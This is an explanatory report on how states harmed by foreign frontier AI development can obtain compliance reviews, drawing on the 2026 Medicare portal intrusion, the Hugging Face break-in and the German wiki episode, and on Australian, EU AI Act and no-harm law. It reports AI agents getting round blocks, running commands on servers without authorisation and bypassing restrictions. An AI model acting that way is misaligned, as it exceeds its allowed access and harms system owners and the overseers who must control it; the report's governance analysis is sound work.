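# Cross-border compliance review of frontier AI development by affected states

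## What cross-border compliance review is

Cross-border compliance review lets a country harmed or seriously endangered by foreign AI development learn from independent experts whether those responsible followed the rules. Suppose a company in country A trains a new model, and the model gets into hospital scheduling systems in country B and damages them. B's government wants to know whether the developer ran the safety tests it had promised and complied with A's law. B has little reason to rely on the developer's account, and A's government may want to protect a valuable company, so B asks for a review by experts who are independent of both.

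In this example, B is the affected state, a country that suffers harm, or is at serious risk of it, from AI training or deployment under another country's jurisdiction. A is the origin state, the country with jurisdiction or control over that activity. Both terms adapt older ones from environmental law. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, defined a "State of origin" and a "State likely to be affected" in its *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The two states need not share a border. The articles are not a treaty; according to the United Nations, the General Assembly took note of them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems that developers build on them. It may have more than one origin state, because a developer headquartered in A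 can rent computing capacity in a third country, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out.

The idea of a compliance review comes from corporate practice. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes an independent outside party assessing whether an AI company follows its safety framework, the document that sets out how the company will keep catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. These reviews are voluntary, and the company itself commissions them. In the cross-border version, a foreign government demands the review, and the reviewer may have to examine the origin state as well as the developer. The Commission's articles would require an origin state to take "all appropriate measures" against significant cross-border harm and to authorise hazardous activities in advance, so a developer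 could follow every rule in state A even though A had failed state B by having too few rules.

Homewood and colleagues also distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework would control the risk if everyone followed it. B may care more about adequacy, because a compliance review can find that the developer kept all its commitments even though the hospitals still went down.

No treaty appears to give B a right to such a review of AI, so the working models come mostly from environmental, nuclear, chemical, biological and aviation law.

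### The five parts of a review

A review between states needs an obligation to measure conduct against, a trigger for the review, a reviewer, access to the evidence, and a consequence after the reviewer reports.

When a company commissions a review, its own framework supplies the obligation, but B has to find one. It might be in a treaty, A's legislation or a promise the developer published, and its scope may be narrower than B expects. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. After an accident with an internal system, a reviewer would first have to establish whether the framework applied.

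The trigger is the event or request that requires or allows a body to open a review. Company reviews can run ad hoc, on a fixed schedule or after a set event. A foreign government must first find out that something happened. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, identified a domestic form of this problem in a United States bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under the bill, regulators could request code, data and model weights, but they would already have to know which companies to investigate. This is circular, because only oversight could compel companies to disclose the information that regulators need to begin it. The Commission's articles set a lower bar for the affected state, which needs "reasonable grounds" for believing that it is at risk and a documented explanation of those grounds.

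It is easy to confuse who conducts a review with what they are allowed to see, because outside experts look independent even when their access is limited. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself set the terms of their review, which covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

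Access also varies in depth. Homewood and colleagues distinguish documents about how a company plans to govern itself, records of how it carries out those plans, inquiries and staff interviews, and technical sources such as codebases and monitoring systems. With only the first kind, a reviewer can confirm that a testing policy exists but learn almost nothing about whether anyone tested the model that caused the damage. The Commission's articles let an origin state withhold information vital to national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, provided it cooperates in good faith and supplies as much information as it can. For frontier AI, that exception could cover most of the technical evidence.

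The consequence may be as light as a private report. Homewood and colleagues would go as far as delaying some development or deployment until the company complies. Between states, the Commission's articles let the affected state seek interim measures before there is any finding, which matters if the model is still running. While the two governments consult, the affected state can ask the origin state to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

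### How it differs from neighbouring procedures

Four other activities overlap with compliance review, and governments may use several of them after the same incident.

- Verification is the technical and physical means of checking whether a claim about AI development is true. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose, for example, power sensors in data centres that would help to show whether the computing a developer declared accounts for all the computing it used.
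- Routine monitoring runs continuously or on a schedule, and nobody needs to suspect anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency works this way when it supplements the information that countries share with on-site inspections, an example that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes as a model for AI data centres.
- A criminal investigation asks whether a person or company committed an offence under a particular country's law. British police pursuing a fraud that someone committed through an American company's AI agent would be conducting one, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes the point that such cases may need enforcement outside British territory.
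- Dispute settlement resolves a claim between states, as when B takes A to arbitration over the cost of repairing its hospital systems.

A review may contribute to any of these procedures. It may use verification tools to establish what the developer did, and its report may later become evidence in an arbitration. But a finding of non-compliance does not by itself determine who pays. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harm is built into AI supply chains and that liability regimes confined to one territory are increasingly inadequate to address it. If that is right, B could learn from a review what the developer did and still have no obvious place to seek compensation.

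### Where harm can start

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring a finished system. The points that matter most to a foreign government are training, internal testing and use, deployment to customers, and the open release of a model's weights.

In the first stage of training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months running examples through the model and adjusting its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Further training refines the model, partly by rewarding it for desirable outputs. If this training gives the model a browser and a live internet connection, its actions can reach other people's computers before the developer has a product. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government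 site. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* says this happened during training, though Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes internet research and does not mention training. Outsiders can see little of the training process. A large data centre is hard to hide, but its existence reveals almost nothing about what a model inside it is doing.

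Developers then test the model and often use it inside the company. Kwon and Casper explain that these internal systems can be riskier than the public versions because companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code, change experimental code or launch new training runs. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations missed, and that it had paused access as a result. Models at this stage can also cause damage outside the company. The Hugging Face intrusion arose from attempts to complete cybersecurity evaluations, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that its main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

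According to Kwon and Casper, internal deployment produces no outside signals, so regulators cannot independently establish which systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Events later in 2026 suggest a qualification, because a system that acts on the open internet leaves traces on machines that its developer does not own. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German software wiki, and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company said the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour in training, evaluation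 or deployment, particularly where it falls short of a conventional security breach. An affected state may therefore discover an early-stage incident that the developer has not reported, but only through luck or the work of volunteers.

Once a system is deployed to customers, many more people can observe what it does. Users complain, researchers probe the system and journalists write about it, and all of them can do so from the affected state. But they cannot see whether the developer ran the required tests before deployment, so B would still need access to the company's records.

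If a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download them. Experts in B could examine the model on their own computers without asking A for permission, although they could not learn from the weights alone how the developer had trained or tested it. The remedy is weaker, however, because developers cannot recall released weights, and users can more easily remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody is monitoring it. A review that begins after an open release can establish fault and perhaps influence the next model, but a review meant to prevent the harm would have to begin before release, during the stages of development that B can see least.

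### Consensus-based and confrontational review

Consensus-based review uses consultation, joint fact-finding or a compliance committee to seek a remedy that both sides accept. Confrontational review lets one state demand review against another's will, through inspection, formal complaint or litigation. Most real procedures fall somewhere between the two, depending on whose consent the review needs, who controls the facts, and what follows a finding.

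Compliance review often differs from a purely consensual arrangement in when the state gives its consent. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* regime agrees in advance to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. It cannot simply decline one later, whereas in a purely consensual arrangement it would decide each time. Even under a gentle procedure, the government may not control whether a review begins. The Aarhus Convention, a European treaty on environmental information, public participation and access to justice, has a compliance committee to which members of the public can bring complaints against their own state. The Irish government called this committee "non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative" in an answer published by the Oireachtas (2018).

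The second element is who controls the facts. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a milder route in which one party asks another to clarify a doubt, and the suspected state has ten days to answer with information it chooses. This can clear up an honest misunderstanding, but it is a poor way to catch a government that is lying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that some governments might spend billions of dollars to conceal violations. In more confrontational reviews, inspectors collect the evidence themselves.

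A finding can lead to anything from advice to a binding judgment. The Aarhus committee's rulings are traditionally classed as non-binding soft law, though *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful?* (2020) reports that some scholars now think they have legal effects.

A single procedure can rank differently on each of these measures. Under the Commission's 2001 articles, if two states cannot agree within six months on how to settle their dispute, either can require an impartial fact-finding commission. If the other state fails to nominate a member within three months, the UN Secretary-General can, on request, appoint a single commissioner from a third country. Opening the inquiry is therefore compulsory, but the articles give the commission no express power to enter a site or seize records, and the parties need only consider its report "in good faith". In the hospital case, B could force an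 inquiry and still receive only the files that A and its developer chose to hand over.

The rules can count that refusal against A without giving anyone a right of entry, so A would keep control of the files. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat non-cooperation as a violation in itself, or as grounds to presume that the state has broken the underlying rule, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

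## What an affected state can do today: Australia and the European Union

An affected state with no treaty right to a review still controls its territory, its laws and access to its customers. Australia and the European Union relied on these powers in 2026, after AI agents from American companies accessed other people's computer systems without permission. Australia had no law written for such an incident and largely had to ask OpenAI what had happened. The EU could demand answers under its AI Act, although lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers an incident that begins inside a lab.

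### The Medicare portal incident

Services Australia, which administers the national health insurance system Medicare, ran a public website for statistics such as medical spending. In June 2026, OpenAI's research team asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. In *Press conference* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese explained that the model was repeatedly blocked and looked for ways around the blocks. It obtained both public and non-public files from the website. Information Age reported that the model had already failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and that it lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models.

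Much of the chronology came out only on 23 November, when Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal at around 4 to 5 a.m. (18 June in the United States). |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after looking back over billions of evaluation and training runs. |
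| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability, informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and takes the portal offline. |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident. |
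| 22 September | Officials hold a technical meeting with OpenAI. |
| 24 September | Albanese speaks to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and makes the incident public. |

In its email, OpenAI explained that a model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface without an account or password. The model had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept its access. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

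OpenAI later told Australia's parliamentary inquiry that the breaches occurred while it was evaluating the model (Pearlman 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Other accounts describe research or training, which may be compatible with this. Which account is right could matter a great deal under a law that exempts testing, as the AI Act does, and OpenAI holds the records that would settle the question.

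The released documents mostly concern the government's own conduct. Services Australia rated the incident low-impact. Its chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent, and ministerial staff worried that the company might go public first. On 19 September, an adviser asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, the government body that assesses advanced models. McDonald answered that it had not, because his team had concentrated on the cyber incident.

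Australia could independently check only its own servers. Penetration testers confirmed that the security hole existed, and analysts searched the logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. On 18 September, while they were still searching, a briefing for Gallagher said there was no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, in wording close to OpenAI's email. The analysts may well have reached the same conclusion on their own. But Gallagher later said officials could not be sure of everything the agent had done until they met with OpenAI on 22 September, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*.

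Server logs can show what an agent did after it arrived, but Australia depended on OpenAI to learn what instructions the company had given the agent, which safeguards it had removed, whether anyone there saw a warning in June, and why about four weeks passed between the internal record and the email.

### Which parts of a review were missing

Of the five parts of a review, Australia had an accidental trigger and fragments of the rest.

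ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that it was uncertain whether the breach violated any Australian law, and the government's later plan to make incident reports mandatory suggests that no existing duty clearly applied. OpenAI did not publish a framework for disclosing this kind of behaviour until mid-September. Press reports quoted in the released emails gave its deadlines as six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and twelve for those that needed a minor investigation. OpenAI took about twenty business days to tell Australia, longer than either of these later deadlines.

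OpenAI's email triggered Australia's response. No Australian agency had noticed the intrusion in the twelve weeks before the email arrived, and OpenAI chose when to send it and to whom.

Australia appointed reviewers to examine its own government. Albanese announced a task force on 24 September under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required the reviewers to determine whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing were fit to handle a cyber incident involving AI. The reviewers were also to recommend what AI companies should have to report in future. The terms did not require them to determine whether OpenAI had followed its own safety commitments in June. Services Australia, whose handling of the email was part of the story, also took part in the review.

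Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was the only body to question OpenAI in public. Altman declined to appear. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew in and apologised on 6 October. He told the committee that OpenAI now notified affected parties immediately, was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, and would monitor training more closely. These commitments are useful, and an independent reviewer could later measure OpenAI's conduct against them. But the committee had no logs or internal records to check his account against.

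Access was therefore voluntary throughout. OpenAI offered evidence, the Signals Directorate asked for context, and the company decided what to hand over.

Albanese said in September that the government would seek urgent advice on whether to refer the incident to the Australian Federal Police. In a statement that Information Age reported in November, the police said they had received no formal report of crime, had not begun a criminal investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage. Because the police had not investigated, their statement did not clear the company.

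The Australian government also seems to have kept the matter between itself and OpenAI. In his opening statement on 24 September, Albanese described a call to Altman but mentioned no approach to the US government, and there appears to be no public record of Australia raising the breach with the United States as an issue between states. The US government had some reason to sympathise, since rogue agents had also got into its own sites, including that of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing*, President Trump used his speech at the United Nations to attack calls for brakes on AI, while Australia joined more than 20 countries in a statement calling for global standards. A formal complaint might have achieved little, but it would have given the United States an occasion to explain what it required of OpenAI.

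### What Australia plans to require

On 10 November, the government published the 18 recommendations of its rapid review and accepted all of them. It withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The recommendations are cautious. One asks the government to "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) set out. Another asks departments to explore a new offence that would apply if a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that ...".

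On the same day, ministers went further than the recommendations and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and mandatory standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation of their models. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, and the regulator would enforce penalties. The government has not yet announced the size of the penalties, but expected to give further details by the end of 2026 and introduce legislation in 2027.

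On paper, this would supply much of what Australia lacked in September, but access to company records remains the weak point. A right to evaluate a model would let investigators see how it behaves now, but after an incident they need records of what the company did months earlier. Prosecutors would have the same difficulty with a failure-to-prevent offence, since they would have to find out what steps the company took. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws.

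The parliamentary committee's final report, which makes 46 recommendations, goes into more detail about evaluation. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the committee's proposal for embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. The committee suggested that labs that train their models offshore could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. This matters because OpenAI's research team, training systems and records are mostly outside Australia. Australia would not have to place an inspector in California, but it would rely on foreign evaluators, and the obvious candidate for an American lab would be an American body, which belongs to the origin state.

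The committee also wants to protect companies that report. Under its proposal, regulators could not base a penalty on information that a company had to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still penalise the company for what they found independently. The protection makes sense if the main problem is that companies stay silent, as when Australia waited twelve weeks for an email. It would be harder to accept when the company is the only source of evidence. A regulator investigating the Medicare breach could have used the government's server logs, but would have needed another way to get OpenAI's records.

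None of this is law yet. The government is also seeking leverage by encouraging AI companies to train models in Australia. It believes local training would give its authorities more "access and influence", and the committee recommended early access to models trained in the country. If companies did train models there, Australia would become an origin state for those models and could regulate their training directly, but this would not help it regulate a model that an American team was running in San Francisco.

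### How the EU's powers work

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, already contains the kind of review that Australia is designing. It regulates "general-purpose AI models" and places extra duties on those with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable. Their developers must test them, including with deliberate attempts to find weaknesses, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against cyberattack. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its powers build up in steps:

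1. Article 2 sets the scope. The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not the provider is based in the EU. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market.
2. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Office can also act without one.
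3. Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and other information from the provider. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
4. If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk.
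5. Article 93 lets the Commission request changes. It can ask the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and it can go as far as asking it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
6. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can incur a fine by refusing documents or access as well as by breaking the underlying rules.

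These steps contain all five parts of a review, and none requires permission from the provider's home government. That makes the Act the strongest existing instrument for an affected state, if the state belongs to the EU. A member country cannot run the procedure itself, because the AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. If country B were in the EU, its government would have to persuade the Commission to act on the damage to its hospitals.

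The procedure also differs from a review against agreed rules. The EU wrote the rules, appoints the reviewers and collects the fines. The reviewers are independent of the developer and of the United States, but they work for the EU, and the United States has no part in the process. An American company might reasonably ask for a more neutral reviewer.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

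The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. In a second set, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and the content of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that they included Chinese companies.

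The security questions related directly to the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

Accounts differ about when the Commission began asking about specific incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying the Euronews report, said the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, and that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.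 But Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the first requests had been general, that the companies had answered them, and that the specific questions had gone out on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that these questions covered how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe.

Some coverage, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, called this an investigation. In Lisbon, Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as something the Commission could open. As far as the public record showed in early November, the Commission had reached only the third step, asking for information. It had announced no Article 92 evaluation in these cases, no corrective measures and no fines.

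Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports as the Act requires. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is relevant to Australia's plans because a legal duty to report helps only after the developer has noticed something, and OpenAI did not discover until August what its agent had done in June. The AI Office has since opened other channels, including complaint and whistleblower tools, which could bring in evidence that a company has missed or withheld.

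### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from testing?

The Commission's legal position is weakest for the kind of incident that hit Australia. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service. His objection follows the wording of the exemption, because a company that loses control of an experiment has not offered anyone a product.

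A Commission official, speaking anonymously, answered that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official cited the Hugging Face break-in, which affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a lab. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said something similar in an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and extended the point to any loss of control that affects the internal market.

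This reading makes sense as policy, because a hospital suffers the same damage whether or not the model that caused it was on sale. But it is open to challenge because the text's test is whether a model has been placed on the market, and this reading replaces that with a test based on harm. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development and leave Europeans "unprotected".

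The Commission has not yet had to decide whether the Act applies to an escaped prototype. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU, so the AI Office can ask how they secure and monitor those models without answering that question. It would have to answer it before evaluating the prototype itself or fining a company for what the prototype did.

### Market access as leverage

Australia and the European Union both require developers to accept review as a condition of doing business there. An affected state can impose this condition without a treaty or the origin state's consent, which is valuable while the US government opposes regulation of the sector. Large companies also have reason to comply. In August 2026, the Commission placed ChatGPT under stricter duties in the Digital Services Act, the EU's online safety law, because the service had more than 45 million monthly users in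 the EU. OpenAI replied that it was preparing to meet those duties, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

How much B gains from this bargain depends on how the model that harmed it reached the world.

If the developer sells the model in B, B can demand documents and access before the model goes on sale or while it is on sale, and can suspend the model if the developer refuses. The EU wrote its rules for this case, and the obstacles are mostly practical. One is that the origin state may delay a review that the developer is willing to accept. The EU waited months to test Mythos, an Anthropic model, after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that the same thing could happen again.

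If the model never leaves the lab, B cannot threaten to take it off the market, but it can still impose the condition on the company. Australia's plan appears to do this by requiring any frontier company that operates there to have security controls at every stage of development. OpenAI would then risk penalties in Australia over the behaviour of a model it had never offered to Australian customers. This approach reaches further than a literal reading of the AI Act, but it fails if the lab sells nothing in B, for example because it works only for its own government or has not yet launched a product.

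The hardest case is a developer that releases open weights and does no business in B. Under the AI Act, an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk, but the developer may have no office or revenue in B and no future product that B could keep out. B could order local companies to stop hosting or using the model, but an attacker abroad could still run a copy against B's hospitals. B might not want a ban anyway. Australia's committee recommended support for adapting models with publicly available weights to build domestic capability, so a ban there would remove models that the country hopes to rely on.

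Jurisdiction limits this route even when the developer sells in the affected state. The people and records are usually abroad, and a regulator cannot search an office in another country without that country's permission. It can fine a company for refusing access, which works if the company values the market more than its secrets. A fine is less useful against a company that supplies a plausible but incomplete set of files.

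Trade retaliation is also a risk. The United States claims that the EU unfairly targets American companies and infringes free speech, and it has put pressure on the Commission over fines under the Digital Services Act. The Commission replies that its digital laws apply wherever a company is based, and it can point to the €550 million fine it imposed on the Chinese marketplace AliExpress in July 2026. That answers the charge of discrimination, but the threat of retaliation remains. The Commission has so far used only mild powers against frontier developers, so the US response to an order taking an American model off the EU market is largely untested.

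Small countries would find this harder. Australia has about 27 million people, fewer than the number of EU users that brought ChatGPT under the stricter rules, and many affected states are much smaller. A developer could leave such a market with little loss, cutting off the country's hospitals and businesses from the service. Australia's committee heard evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can already affect access to advanced models, even when the supplier is in a friendly country.

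A small state would also need experts. The EU's AI Office has around 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few. Other countries also cannot read the EU's results, because Regnier would not give details of what companies had told the Commission. Unless the Commission shares that information, a small state would have to repeat the work with fewer people and less bargaining power.

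## When a state counts as affected

A country whose market is too small to give it bargaining power needs another basis for its claim. The most obvious is the no-harm rule of international law, which requires states to take reasonable care, known as due diligence, that activities under their control do not seriously damage other states. Courts have applied the rule for decades, though mainly to hazards such as smoke, sea mines and river pollution. Country B, whose hospitals a foreign AI model disrupted, has a fair chance of counting as affected under the rule. A country that lost only data would have a weaker case. The rule alone would not give either country an independent review.

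### Where the rule comes from

Lawyers usually trace the rule to a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes drifted south and damaged land in Washington State. In 1941, an arbitral tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes such injury in another state. The rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury was "clear and convincing". A private company ran the smelter, but the tribunal gave Canada the duty of making sure the company followed the rule.

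The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, stated a broader version in 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on their shared river, the Court said a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.

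In 2001, the International Law Commission turned the rule into a set of detailed duties. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) explains what the Commission meant by each article. The Commission's UN web page, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on the articles, so B would have to show that any article it relied on reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

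In July 2025, the Court applied the no-harm rule to climate change (*Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). It held that a risk of significant harm can arise from the combined acts of several states and of private actors under their jurisdiction. It rejected some states' argument that the rule covers only direct harm across a border, such as smoke from one factory, and not a global process with countless sources. This would help B against a developer who argued that too many companies and users had contributed to the damage. But the opinion concerns the environment, and Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States' legal obligations* notes that it does not bind states, although all 15 judges supported it.

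Due diligence is a duty to make a proper effort, so B could not prove a breach just by showing harm to its hospitals. It would have to show that A's government failed to make that effort. The International Law Commission describes the care "expected of a good Government", which has suitable laws and enough resources to monitor hazardous activities. It expects more of rich states than of poor ones and more care where the danger is greater, and it expects governments to keep up with new technology.

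State A could not defend itself by saying that its law imposed no duties on AI developers. Britain tried a similar defence in the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. It claimed to owe only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a state's duty to amend inadequate laws. Private ownership of the developer is no defence either. After chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence.

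### How much harm, and how likely

Under the 2001 articles, harm must be "significant", which the Commission places above "detectable" but below "serious" or "substantial". The harm must have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry or property, and that effect must be objectively measurable. The hospital case should meet this threshold, because B could count cancelled operations and injured patients. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal was detectable, but the known damage was small.

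The threshold for significant harm can change over time. The International Law Commission observes that people may come to value a resource they once ignored, so that a loss they would once have tolerated becomes significant. Governments might similarly come to regard unauthorised access to their systems as significant harm, even when the intruder takes little.

A state can also count as affected before any harm occurs. The articles cover activities with a high probability of significant harm and those with a low probability of disastrous harm. They exclude activities with only a very low probability of significant but not disastrous harm.

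The Commission included unlikely disasters because it measures risk by combining an accident's probability with its size. It gives no formula, but expected loss, the product of the two, illustrates the reasoning. An activity with a one-in-two chance of causing $200 million of damage abroad has an expected loss of $100 million, as does one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion. A rule based only on probability would cover the frequent, smaller accident but miss the rare catastrophe, which is the main danger with something like a nuclear plant. The Commission also points out that compensation often cannot restore what an accident destroyed, so it makes sense to act beforehand.

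Whether a risk exists depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known at the time, not on the judgment of the developer or B alone. A developer that underestimated the danger, or never noticed it, could still be carrying out a risky activity. But an accident that no informed observer could have foreseen would not prove that the activity was risky beforehand.

This assessment can change while an activity continues. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and says that new scientific knowledge can have the same effect. The incidents of summer 2026 probably changed the assessment for AI agents. In early 2026, a government might have been able to say that nobody expected an agent to break into foreign computers while doing research or taking a test, but it could hardly say so a year later.

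### Whether digital harm counts as physical

The largest obstacle is Article 1, which limits the articles to activities that may cause significant harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this condition to keep the subject manageable by excluding harm from monetary or socio-economic policy, such as when a rise in interest rates in one country causes unemployment in another. It does not seem to have considered computers. The commentary's examples include reservoirs, motorways and stockpiled weapons.

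The Commission's commentary requires that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm follow from that quality, so how well a digital incident fits depends on what happened. B might argue that all computing is physical because it moves electrons and changes what is stored on disks. That reading would also cover bank transfers, and the Commission clearly meant to leave out monetary policy.

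An intrusion that disables hospital systems has the best chance of making B an affected state, since patients may suffer bodily injury. The Commission's general commentary also refers to tracing harm back through several intermediate links. A's lawyers would focus on the start of that chain, arguing that the danger came from what the software did and that no physical property of the data centre hurt anyone in B.

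Theft of a dataset does not fit well with the articles' definition of harm, which covers harm to persons, property or the environment. The owner usually still has the data but loses privacy, secrecy or commercial advantage. B could argue that a loss of privacy harms persons, or that data is property, but it still could not point to a physical consequence. Its position would be stronger if the thief used stolen passwords to shut down a water plant.

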